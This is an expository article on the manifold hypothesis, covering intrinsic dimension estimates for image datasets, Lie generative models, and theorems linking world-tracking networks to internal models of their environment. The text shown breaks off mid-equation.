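# The manifold hypothesis and hierarchy in neural networks that track structured data

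## What the manifold hypothesis claims about data and about networks

According to the manifold hypothesis, data with many dimensions usually varies in far fewer ways than it has dimensions. Suppose a fixed camera photographs an object on a turntable. Each photograph has a million pixels, so it is a point in a space with a million axes, one for each pixel's brightness. Almost every point in that space is a picture of random static. The photographs of the object occupy a thin loop within it, because a single number, the angle of the turntable, determines all million brightness values, and a full turn brings back the first picture. *Algorithms for manifold learning* (Cayton, 2005), an early survey, gives a similar example using video frames of a person rotating their head. Each frame has as many dimensions as pixels, although only a couple of quantities govern the frames.

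Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks. A network that receives the photographs turns each one into another long list of numbers, the activity of its units, and these lists may also fill only a thin part of the space of possible lists. Some theorists argue that this must happen in any network that successfully tracks structured input, and that the thin part has levels, with finer distinctions inside coarser ones.

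### Terms

A manifold is a set of points that looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension d around each of its points. In the formal definition that Cayton uses, every point has a neighbourhood that a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries into d-dimensional space. Such a map is a chart, and it gives each nearby point d coordinates. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold, and the pages of an atlas are charts of it. A figure of eight is not a manifold, since the neighbourhood of the crossing looks like a cross and no stretch of line does. One chart is often too few. The turntable loop needs at least two, because an angle that runs from 0 to 360 degrees jumps at the join. (Cayton assumes a single chart throughout, on the ground that every smooth compact manifold has one; the circle is a counterexample.)

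The number d is the intrinsic dimension, which is how many independent coordinates it takes to locate a point on the set. The linear dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the set. A circle has intrinsic dimension one and linear dimension two, but the difference can be much larger. If a spot of light moves along a row of a thousand pixels, lighting them one at a time, its position is one number, but the thousand resulting pictures are mutually perpendicular vectors, so their linear dimension is a thousand. Principal component analysis, the standard method for reducing dimensions, finds the straight directions along which data varies most, so it overestimates the intrinsic dimension when the set curves. Cayton's example is the "swiss roll", a flat sheet curled up in three dimensions. Principal component analysis gives the sheet three dimensions, although two coordinates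 locate any point on it.

A representation is the pattern of activity, a vector of numbers, that an input produces in a network or in one of its layers. The same input has different representations in different networks. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) imagines two image classifiers that encode the same cat, one as 512 numbers and the other as 2048, with no visible relation between the two lists. The individual numbers are largely accidents of architecture and training. Questions about manifolds concern properties that could stay the same despite these differences, such as which inputs lie close together and how many independent directions of variation there are.

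A latent variable is a hidden parameter of the process that generates the data, like the angle of the turntable. A generative model is the rule that turns latent variables into observations; here it is the physics of the object, the light and the camera.

A symmetry is a transformation that carries members of a set to other members, or solutions of an equation to other solutions. Rotating a circle about its centre moves every point to another point of the same circle. If an equation requires a quantity x to stay constant over time, then x = 3 and x = 5 are both solutions, and adding a constant to x is a symmetry. An invariant system gives the same response when its input is transformed. An equivariant system gives a response that has undergone the corresponding transformation. If φ is the response, I the image and γ the transformation, invariance means φ(γ·I) = φ(I) and equivariance means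 φ(γ·I) = γ·φ(I). A detector that outputs "cat" or "not cat" should be invariant when the cat walks to the left. Ruffini (2025), in *Compositional Symmetry as Compression*, points out that a system that must follow the cat around the room should be equivariant, because it has to register the changes that the detector discards.

### Three claims under one name

"The manifold hypothesis" can mean any of the following.

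- Claim A: the data lies near a manifold of low intrinsic dimension.
- Claim B: the activity of a network trained on that data lies near such a manifold too.
- Claim C: the activity has nested levels, with coarse distinctions marking out large regions and finer distinctions marking out smaller, lower-dimensional regions inside them.

Writers often conflate the claim about data with the claim about networks. *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent* (Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek, 2025) states the hypothesis for "natural data (including neuroimaging data)", which covers both a photograph and the brain activity of someone looking at it. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a widely read review, separates manifolds from hierarchy. It lists "manifolds" and "a hierarchical organization of explanatory factors" as separate items among the general assumptions about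 the world that a learning system can exploit. They are right to separate the two, since the turntable photographs form a manifold with little or no hierarchy, and a family tree of discrete categories is a hierarchy with no continuous surface.

Evidence against claim A would be data in which the number of independent coordinates grows as fast as the number of measurements. The extreme case, which Ruffini and colleagues mention, is a picture in which every pixel varies independently. Data could also contradict the claim more subtly, by having few dimensions everywhere but a different number in different places, or by branching like the figure of eight. Such data would be low-dimensional without being a manifold, and a single average dimension would not show this.

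In many networks, part of claim B follows from claim A, whether or not the network has learned anything. A feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, computes its activity as a fixed function of the input. The functions in common use stretch distances by at most a bounded factor, so they cannot spread a curve out into a surface. They can bend the curve, make it cross itself, and greatly raise its linear dimension. If data lay exactly on a curve, the activity would therefore also lie on a curve, except at any crossings. Claim B has more content when data lies only near a manifold, since a network may amplify the small deviations, and still more in a recurrent network, whose state depends on its own past as well as the present input. Evidence against B would be activity that spreads over nearly as many dimensions as the network has units while the input varies in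 only a few ways. Low-dimensional activity does not establish claim A, because a layer of three units forces any data into three dimensions.

Claim C cannot be false on a weak reading, because the representations of white cats lie among those of cats simply because white cats are cats. A version worth testing must include a claim about how the activity is laid out, for instance that the broad categories form tighter groups than arbitrary collections of the same size, or that removing fine detail leaves a simpler manifold on which the coarse distinctions survive. Suppose a lamp also circles the turntable, and a network's activity traces out the resulting two-angle surface, a torus. That activity satisfies B but doesn't support C, since neither angle is a refinement of the other.

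### From a family of algorithms to a formal statement

Claim A has a long history. In December 2000, *Science* published two algorithms for recovering hidden parameters from high-dimensional data: Isomap, by Tenenbaum and colleagues, and locally linear embedding, by Roweis and Saul. The accompanying commentary, *The Manifold Ways of Perception* (Seung and Lee, 2000), connected both to the question of how an observer can see a constantly changing image as the same object.

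Isomap shows how the early methods worked. It links each data point to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between far-apart points along the shortest chain of links, so that the route follows the surface instead of cutting across gaps. Then it looks for an arrangement of the points in a few dimensions whose straight-line distances match those route lengths. On 698 pictures of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels, the first coordinate it recovered corresponded closely to how far the face had turned left or right. Cayton sets out a guarantee for the method under two demanding conditions. The data must sample the manifold well everywhere, and the space of hidden parameters must have no holes. A face that turns from side to side meets the second condition, but a turntable that goes all the way round does not, because its angles form a closed loop.

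The field became known as manifold learning. In 2005, Cayton was cautious about how widely its founding assumption held, writing that the extent of manifold structure in real data was "still being explored" and that video and images were the best examples. By the time of Bengio and colleagues' review, the assumption had become a general principle for designing learning systems. It states that probability concentrates near regions of much smaller dimension than the space containing the data.

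That wording doesn't limit how complicated the manifold may be, and without a limit the claim is trivially true of any finite dataset. For example, a single smooth curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold, can pass exactly through the points representing ten thousand pictures of pure static. But the curve is very long and winding, and a new picture of static will fall nowhere near it. Ruling out such curves requires bounds on their length and winding.

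Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, consider smooth manifolds inside a ball of radius one, with a given dimension d, volume at most V and reach at least τ. Volume means length for a curve and area for a surface. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, since the centre is equally near to every point of the circle. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or if two stretches of it pass close to each other. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, point out that a lower bound on reach also limits how much of the surrounding space a manifold can fill, and hence its volume.

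The misfit between manifold and data is the average squared distance from a random data point to the manifold. Given a tolerated misfit ε, Fefferman and colleagues' procedure takes random samples and returns one of two verdicts, correct with whatever probability the user has set:

- some manifold with volume at most kV and reach at least τ/k has misfit at most kε;
- no manifold with volume at most V/k and reach at least kτ has misfit as low as ε/k.

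Here k is a constant that depends only on d. Both statements can be true together, so there is a grey zone in which either verdict is correct. The number of samples required grows roughly in proportion to

V · ( 1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2) ),

divided by ε², with some logarithmic factors on top. The number of pixels does not appear. A million-pixel photograph needs no more samples than a thousand-pixel one if the manifold is equally simple. Complexity is what costs: for a surface (d = 2), halving the permitted reach quadruples the first term and doubles the second. As V grows or τ shrinks the requirement increases without limit, which is the threaded curve again, since a family of manifolds rich enough to fit anything needs unlimited data before a good fit means something. The amount of computation, moreover, grows exponentially with V/τᵈ and with the sample size, so the result is more useful as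 a definition than as a tool. It makes claim A a statement about four numbers, d, V, τ and ε. Most studies that report a low-dimensional manifold give only the first of them.

### The data-tracking argument in four steps

Claim A is about the data alone. Ruffini and colleagues set out to derive claims B and C from it for networks that satisfy a further requirement called world tracking. This requires part of the network's state, the readout, to match the input as the input changes. Their motivation is a theory of the mind in which brains and other agents compress their sensory streams by running short programs that reproduce them, but the argument applies to any network whose state changes smoothly in time.

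Their example is a person watching a moving hand. About 100 parameters (M) describe the hand's posture. The image reaches the brain through roughly a million optic nerve fibres (Y), and the brain's state has at least one coordinate for each of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons (X). The state x obeys the equation dx/dt = F(x; w, I), where w stands for the fixed connection weights and I for the current image. Tracking requires the readout p(x) to stay approximately equal to I.

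1. *A few composed transformations generate the world.* A smooth rule turns the M parameters into images, and one can reach any image of the hand from a reference image I₀ by applying a transformation γ, so that I = γ·I₀. These transformations form a Lie pseudogroup, a family built up from small steps in a limited number of basic directions, the generators, in which each transformation need only make sense locally. A jointed robot cat is the clearest case. Each joint contributes a rotation, and the position of a claw is the product of all the rotations between the body and the claw, in order.

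2. *Tracking makes the network share those symmetries.* With one fixed set of weights, the network has to follow every image that the transformations can produce. Ruffini and colleagues infer that its equations must be equivariant: F(γ·x; w, γ·I) = γ·F(x; w, I), and likewise p(γ·x) = γ·p(x). Each generator then imposes its own condition on the weights.

3. *Shared symmetries confine the activity.* Hold the hand still, and the readout must hold still too, so Y quantities stay constant while the rest of the state moves. The authors compare this to Noether's theorem in physics, which pairs every continuous symmetry of a system with a conserved quantity. A toy example shows why they think tracking and conservation belong together. If x never changes and y grows at a steady rate, one can demand that x equal some constant, because x is constant already; the same demand on y has no solution. By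 Ruffini's count, a still image leaves the activity X − Y dimensions, and a slowly changing one adds at most M more.

4. *Composition makes the confinement nested.* Since the transformations come in layers, one can leave out some generators at a time and obtain a series of smaller and smaller families. Each family goes with a reduced manifold inside the one before. In Ruffini and colleagues' illustration, recognising a cat restricts the network's state to one region, and registering that the cat is white with blue eyes restricts it to a smaller region within that. Ruffini's later paper matches the levels to the controls an animator uses for a digital cat, from the camera and the body through the spine and limbs to the face, the fur and the lighting.

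Step 1 is a specific version of claim A, steps 2 and 3 lead to claim B, and step 4 leads to claim C. Ruffini and colleagues accept that tracking fails when the input departs from the generative model, and the activity may then no longer be confined. Ruffini adds that the scheme may break down where the space of latent variables is very complex.

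## Why natural data may have few degrees of freedom

Step 1 of the tracking argument is stronger than claim A because it adds that a small set of repeatable transformations connects the points on the data's manifold.

### Pictures as transformations of one picture

Ruffini and colleagues define a generative model as a smooth function f from a configuration space C, which has M dimensions, to images with Y pixels, where M is much smaller than Y. A point c in C is one complete setting of the hidden parameters, and f(c) is the resulting image. For the turntable, C is a circle, M is 1 and Y is a million. A smooth function cannot raise the dimension of a set, so any data from such a model satisfies claim A.

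A Lie generative model meets a further condition. Choose a reference configuration c₀, with its picture I₀ = f(c₀). For every other configuration c there must be a transformation γ that leads to it from c₀, so that

I = f(c) = f(γ·c₀) = γ·I₀.

The dot means "apply", and how a transformation is applied depends on the object. Rotating a three-dimensional model of a cat multiplies its coordinates by a matrix, while the same rotation rearranges the pixels of a photograph in a complicated, nonlinear way. Any configuration can serve as the reference, because the transformations can turn it into any other.

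Large transformations come from repeating small ones. If T₁, …, Tᵣ are the generators and θ₁, …, θᵣ the amounts of each, then

γ = exp(Σ θₖTₖ) = lim (1 + (1/n) Σ θₖTₖ)ⁿ as n grows without limit.

Rotation in a plane, for example, has a single generator T, which sends the point (x, y) to (−y, x). The small step 1 + εT moves (x, y) to (x − εy, y + εx), at right angles to the line from the centre. We can approximate a 90-degree rotation of the point (1, 0) by dividing θ = π/2 into n equal steps. One step leaves the point at an angle of 57.5 degrees and 86% too far from the centre. Ten steps bring it to 89.3 degrees and 13% too far out, and with a thousand the error in distance is about 0.1%. As n grows, the product of the steps approaches the exponential exp(θT), which is the exact rotation. Products of such exponentials give every transformation that can be built up continuously from doing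 nothing, but they cannot produce a mirror reflection, because no series of small rotations turns a left hand into a right hand.

In a group, any transformation can follow any other, but this is often impossible with real parameters. If an elbow bends from 0 to 150 degrees, it can bend 90 degrees further from 20 degrees but not from 100. A Lie pseudogroup allows for such limits by giving each transformation its own domain, and two transformations combine only where the result of the first falls inside the domain of the second. The overall shape of the configuration space can also make pseudogroups necessary. For example, no group with finitely many generators can carry each point on the surface of a two-holed pretzel to every other, although it is easy to define small slides within a patch.

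This flexibility makes the definition easy to satisfy. On a small patch of any configuration space, the M operations that each increase one coordinate a little connect all the points. Every smooth generative model is therefore locally a Lie generative model, as Ruffini and colleagues acknowledge. The smooth rearrangements of a whole connected configuration space also connect all its points, but that family has infinitely many generators. Step 1 is substantive only if a few generators work over a large region, as the rotation of a joint does.

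### A leg with two joints

The jointed robot cat meets this stronger condition. Consider one foreleg moving in a plane, with an upper segment of 12 cm and a lower segment of 10 cm. In its home position the leg is straight, so the shoulder is at (0, 0), the elbow at (12, 0) and the claw at (22, 0). The product-of-exponentials formula from robotics gives the position of the claw after both joints turn:

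claw = exp(θ₁S₁) · exp(θ₂S₂) · (22, 0).

Here S₁ generates rotation about the shoulder and S₂ generates rotation about the elbow's home position. The factor on the right acts first. Turning the elbow by 90 degrees takes the claw from (22, 0) to (12, 10). Turning the shoulder by 30 degrees then swings the whole leg and brings the claw to about (5.4, 14.7).

The order of the rotations matters. If the shoulder turns first, the claw moves to (19.1, 11), and a 90-degree turn about (12, 0) then moves it to (1.0, 7.1). A real leg can't do this, because the elbow is no longer at (12, 0), and turning about its old position pulls the upper segment off the shoulder. The formula works because it applies the rotation at the joint furthest from the body first, before the joints closer to the body have moved.

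A full cat needs more parameters, though not many more. For his digital cat, a character in the animation program Blender, Ruffini counts 6 for the camera's position and orientation plus the lens, 6 for the body, 20 to 40 for joint angles, 10 to 30 for the shape of the face, 3 to 8 for the fur and 9 for the lighting. The total is 55 to 100 numbers, while one high-definition frame contains about six million.

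### Symmetry and short programs

Ruffini and colleagues are interested in generators because of their link to compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose a camera photographs the two-jointed leg at every whole-degree setting of both joints, ignoring any limits on how far they turn. The 129,600 pictures take up about 130 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. A program can reproduce them all from one description of the leg and camera and two nested loops, one for each joint, because it reuses the same small rotations.

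Having few parameters is not enough for this. A program that numbers 129,600 unrelated pictures and takes the number as its only parameter has M = 1, but it must contain every picture in full. Ruffini and colleagues require f to be smooth to exclude such lookup tables. Smoothness alone is not sufficient, because the curve threaded through pictures of static is also smooth, and a program that draws it has to store the pictures in some form. Excluding the table requires a limit on the program's length, or bounds on the manifold like those of Fefferman and colleagues.

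Ruffini and colleagues also ask whether every highly compressible dataset must have symmetries that a group can describe. They argue intuitively that it must, since a short program that produces a lot of data has to repeat operations, but they leave a rigorous answer to future work. Repetition does not have to be smooth, however, so continuous symmetry is only one of several ways for data to be compressible. For example, a few lines of code can turn each whole number into a different picture that looks like static. The collection has a very short description, yet neighbouring numbers give unrelated pictures, and no small transformation turns one into the next.

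### Measuring the dimension of images

Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a dataset without knowing how it arose, by using the distances between neighbouring points. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. In high dimensions most of the neighbours within a radius therefore lie close to its edge, at nearly equal distances. If Tⱼ(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension at x is

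d(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log( Tₖ(x) / Tⱼ(x) ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k−1.

With k = 3, neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2 give an estimate of 2.0. Neighbours at 1.8, 1.9 and 2 give 12.8.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this estimator to seven standard image collections and averaged the inverse estimates over the images.

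| Collection | Content | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | photographed house numbers | 9 | 19 |
| CelebA | celebrities' faces | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 categories | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 26 | 43 |

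An ImageNet picture at the usual size consists of 150,528 numbers, so even the highest estimate is smaller by a factor of 3,500.

Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on pictures whose dimension they could control. They used a network that turns 128 latent numbers into a picture of a dog, and set all but a few of those numbers to zero. The number left free is an upper limit on the dimension of the pictures. With 10,000 pictures and k = 5, the estimates were 4.1 for 4 free numbers, 9.3 for 8 and 15.7 for 16. With more free numbers, the estimates fell further below the limit, at 23.5 for 32, 28.7 for 64 and 28.5 for 128. The pictures' true dimension may also be below the limit, since the network may not use all its latent numbers. That explanation doesn't apply to a second test, in which they added random noise with 2,560 independent dimensions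 to the real photographs in CIFAR-10. The estimates rose only to between 136 and 197, which is too low by a factor of at least 13, probably, they suggest, because there were too few pictures.

The figures for rich collections such as ImageNet are therefore safer to treat as lower bounds than as measurements. Other estimators also give different results. For CIFAR-10, this method gives 21 with k = 5, while three alternatives gave 7, 11 and 96. Pope and colleagues preferred their method because the alternatives missed the known dimension of the generated dog images. All four estimates are much smaller than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the part of claim A that says the dimension is low looks secure for images, although the exact dimension is still uncertain.

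One of their experiments bears more directly on step 1. They took letters in different typefaces and applied up to four transformations: scaling, translation, rotation and shearing. With k = 5, the estimated dimension rose from 3.2 with no transformations to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 as they added them one by one. Continuous transformations do raise the measured dimension, then, though the last one raised it by only 0.6 when it should have added at least one. But a low estimate for natural photographs would not single out a Lie generative model, because any other smooth model with few parameters predicts one too.

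### One manifold or many

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that this is unrealistic even for handwritten digits, since drawing an 8 involves more choices than drawing a 1. They propose that images lie on several separate manifolds whose dimensions can differ, and they tested independently whether the manifolds are separate and whether their dimensions differ.

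Brown and colleagues tested whether the data lies in separate pieces by using the fact that a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. Many image generators pass a connected cloud of random numbers through a continuous network, so their output is connected too. If the real data is in several pieces, such a generator has to fill the gaps with pictures that belong to no class, and a set of generators, one for each class, should do better with the same total amount of computation. FID measures the statistical difference between generated and real pictures, so a lower score is better. Separate generators lowered FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST, from 51.2 to 36.8 on pictures of clothing and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the pictures at random instead of by class gave worse scores than a single generator on all three datasets, so the gain did not come from having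 more generators.

The other collections gave weaker evidence. On the house numbers, dividing the pictures at random worked as well as dividing them by digit with this type of generator, though not with another. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse than a single one (209.9 against 145.0), which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few pictures per class. The test also has trouble distinguishing gaps from sparsely populated bridges, because a region with very few pictures would be about as difficult for a single generator as an empty one.

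To test the other half of the proposal, they estimated the dimension of each class separately, using the same estimator as Pope and colleagues. The estimates varied widely between classes in every collection except the house numbers. In CIFAR-100, three image classifiers tended to be less accurate on classes with higher dimension. The correlations were between −0.24 and −0.27, so dimension accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy.

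In an artificial example, they generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers letting all 120 latent numbers vary, and another 64,000 letting only one vary. The estimated dimensions were 22 and 3. The estimate for the two sets together was 5, which shows how misleading a single estimate can be, since it describes neither set. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) accordingly treats the union of manifolds as a generalisation of the original hypothesis.

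A union of manifolds is a problem for step 1. Smooth, reversible transformations preserve dimension and cannot cross gaps between manifolds, so no Lie generative model can turn a 1 into an 8 if the two digits lie on separate manifolds. At best, each category has its own model, and a discrete variable selects the category. Ruffini and colleagues' definitions fit the images of a single category, such as cats or hands. A network that receives images of a cat and then of a passing car must track a change that no generator produces.

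### Where the transformations run out

Text is discrete, with no small step from the word "cat" to the word "dog" that a generator could repeat. A grammar, which builds sentences by applying discrete rules, is a more natural generative model for text.

Occlusion can make a transformation's effect on an image ambiguous, even when the world itself moves smoothly. If a curtain hides the robot's leg and only the claw is visible, two configurations can produce identical pictures. The claw reaches the point (5.4, 14.7) with the elbow at 90 degrees and the shoulder at 30, but also with the elbow at −90 degrees and the shoulder at about 110. If the elbow angle then increases by 10 degrees, the claw ends up 14.2 cm from the shoulder in the first case and 16.9 cm in the second. The expression γ·I therefore has no single value, and Ruffini and colleagues note that the action on images may be "multi-valued"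 for this reason. This affects step 2, because its equivariance condition relies on γ·I. A network could avoid the problem by storing earlier frames in which the leg was visible, but it would then be tracking the leg's configuration, which contains more information than the current image.

The dimension also changes when part of an object is hidden. While the cat's tail is behind its body, the tail's joint angles do not affect the picture, so the set of pictures has fewer dimensions there than where the tail is visible. The dimension then varies within one connected piece. Brown and colleagues recognise this as a realistic possibility, but their hypothesis does not cover it.

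Finally, many categories may have no finite set of transformations. A robot with rigid joints has one by construction, but real cats differ in ways that nobody has parameterised. Ruffini and colleagues concede that it is not always clear whether a finite Lie group underlies even pictures from animation programs or generative networks. They assume one for simplicity.

### When few dimensions make learning easy

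Networks appear to learn more easily from data with few degrees of freedom. Pope and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two breeds of dog in generated pictures. As they raised the number of free latent variables from 16 to 128, the classifier needed more examples to reach a given accuracy. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little or no difference.

Low-dimensional data can still be hard to learn from, however. Kiani, Wang and Weber prove in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* that a network with one hidden layer can be exponentially hard to learn from examples even when all the inputs lie on a smooth curve. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, about 10³⁰ when n is 100. The proof constructs a curve that visits exponentially many of the cube's corner regions, so existing hardness results for functions of n yes-or-no inputs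 carry over. It covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data known only to limited precision, as most practical training methods do. The hard cases persist even when a minimum reach limits how sharply the curve may bend, as long as that minimum grows more slowly than √n, the length of the cube's longest diagonal.

Learning is tractable when a number of samples polynomial in n and 1/ε is enough to put nearly every point of the manifold within a distance ε of some sample. The output of a network with few layers and moderate weights changes at a limited rate, so a learner can predict its value at a new point from the nearest sample. Under standard regularity assumptions, covering the manifold this way takes roughly V/εᵈ samples, where V is the manifold's volume and d its dimension, so neither can be too large. V is bounded if, for example, the manifold curves back on itself everywhere,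 as a sphere does.

The theorem treats d as a fixed constant, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. Halving ε multiplies that number by four on a surface and by about nine trillion in 43 dimensions, the higher estimate for ImageNet. Networks learn to classify ImageNet from roughly a million pictures, so they cannot be relying on dense coverage. Kiani, Wang and Weber think real data probably falls between their two cases, with properties such as dimension varying from place to place, but they have no proof either way for such data.

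Ruffini proposes that reusable generators supply the missing structure. A learner that had to memorise every whole-degree pose of the two-jointed leg would need 129,600 examples. If it could learn each joint's effect separately and already had the rule for combining those effects, it might need only 360 examples per joint.

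## What tracking demands of a network, and whether it must copy the data's symmetries

Reusable generators help a network only if its own equations reflect them in some way. Step 2 of the tracking argument holds that the equations of any network that keeps up with its input must do so. Ruffini and colleagues start from an idea in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, that whatever copes well with its surroundings contains a model of them. Researchers have proved several versions of this idea, with different meanings of "model". Current AI researchers use the word just as loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together.

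### Why a good regulator might need a model

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem with the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They considered a system with several possible states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both. The best regulators minimise the outcome's entropy, making it as predictable as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as requiring the simplest of these regulators to be a homomorphic image of the system, which is a coarser version of it in which some states merge. The theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

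Suppose a machine displays a number from 1 to 4, and an attendant keeps it running by pressing a red button for odd numbers and a blue button for even ones. The attendant's responses merge the four states into two, and this two-state summary is the model. Now add a green button that does the same thing as the red one. An attendant who tosses a coin to choose between red and green does equally well, but the number displayed no longer determines the response. Conant and Ashby's theorem excludes this attendant as needlessly complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore object, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, that Conant and Ashby proved their claim only for some good regulators, although the slogan covers all of them.

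Richens, Abel and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If the red button worked for every number, the simplest good attendant would always press red. This constant response would count as a model of the machine, although it contains no information about the machine's state.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that covers every good regulator, including one that has only a limited sensor for its environment. The agent and environment change in discrete, deterministic steps. The agent regulates if there is a set of joint states, all within the acceptable range, that the pair never leaves once inside. For example, a room might warm by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cool at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on,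 its temperature repeats the cycle 19, 20, 21, 20. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs also update correctly. If the heater is on and the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", which is consistent with a temperature of 21.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator in this way, but they accept that the interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so the belief that the observer attributes to it never changes. Because the theorem covers such cases, it can't show that a network has any particular internal structure.

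### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a more substantive result, the internal model principle, from work by Francis and Wonham in 1976. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one, u the heating, and d a constant draught, with dx/dt = −x + u + d. A controller that reacts only to the present error, with u = −9x, leaves a permanent error of d/10. The error disappears if the controller also accumulates past errors in a variable z, so that dz/dt = x and u = −9x − z. The system then settles at x = 0 and z = d. Once the error is gone, dz/dt = 0, which is also the equation of a constant draught. If the draught rose and fell as a sine wave, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same frequency to eliminate the error.

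*Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024) describes the standard linear set-up, in which an "exosystem" dv/dt = Sv generates both the disturbances and the target that the output has to follow. The internal model principle therefore covers tracking as well as regulation. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) proves a precise version for a controller that already keeps the whole system stable. Such a controller eliminates the error robustly (even when the system differs somewhat from its design) if and only if it contains a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each output.

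Real networks are not linear. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, reconstruct a more general version by Hepburn and Wonham, which divides the world into an environment, a "plant" (the thing under control) and a controller. It makes four assumptions:

- the environment runs on its own and disturbs the plant, while the controller sees the plant's full state;
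- from every starting point, the system eventually reaches the target states and stays there;
- once it is there, the controller changes without reacting to the plant;
- after settling, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

The settled controller is therefore a simplified copy of the settled environment. Some function maps each environment state to a controller state, and advancing the environment one step and then applying the function gives the same controller state as applying the function first and then advancing the controller one step.

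Baltieri and colleagues doubt some of these assumptions. A controller that has to keep correcting for noise never stops reacting to the plant. They also find the one-to-one pairing of environment and system hard to justify, and without it the controller models only the combination of environment, plant and itself. Even if every assumption holds, the conclusion applies only to states the system has already settled into, and doesn't restrict how the controller reaches them.

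### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues study general competence instead of regulation. Their environment has finitely many states, all fully observed by the agent. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is given goals of up to n successive sub-goals. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

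They show that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can work out the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose pulling a lever delivers food with probability P. The experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals: pull the lever 100 times and get food at most k times, or pull it 100 times and get food more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. If P is 0.7, an ideal agent goes for "more than k" as long as k is 69 or less, and for "at most k" from 70 upwards. The switch reveals P without any look inside the agent. For imperfect agents, the error of the estimate is at most

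√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. So an agent that can do reasonably well at very long tasks must have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The probabilities recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent only partly observes. It also shows that a much smaller collection of goals is enough.

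This is the strongest of the results about models, but it gives limited support to the tracking argument. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for goals about the next step need not have learned the transition probabilities. Ruffini and colleagues' tracking condition is closer to that case, since it requires a match with the present image and no planning, although the agents in their wider theory do plan. The proof also uses an agent's choices and ignores its internal activity, so a network could satisfy the theorem by storing the probabilities in a plain table, with no trace of the environment's symmetries.

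### The tracking equations

Ruffini and colleagues therefore need an argument of their own to get from tracking to symmetry. With the image written as Iθ, to show that it depends on the parameters θ, their two tracking conditions are

dx/dt = F(x; w, Iθ(t)) and p(x) ≈ Iθ(t).

The readout p selects some of the coordinates of the state x. With arbitrary weights w, the two conditions usually conflict. The first equation and a starting state determine x, and therefore p(x), at all later times, and there is no reason for p(x) to resemble the image. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total squared mismatch, ∫‖p(x(t; w)) − Iθ(t)‖² dt. Ruffini and colleagues assume that training has succeeded and ask what the weights must then be like.

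The match can only be approximate, and it takes time to establish. To describe the approach, they define the error E = p(x) − Iθ and the function V = ½‖E‖². If V never increases, it is a Lyapunov function for the system and works like the energy of a pendulum with friction. A feedback term uses the error to correct the state:

dx/dt = F(x; w, Iθ) + K E.

The gain K is a matrix that turns an error into a push on the state. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate

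dV/dt = Eᵀ( Dp·F + Dp·K·E − dIθ/dt ),

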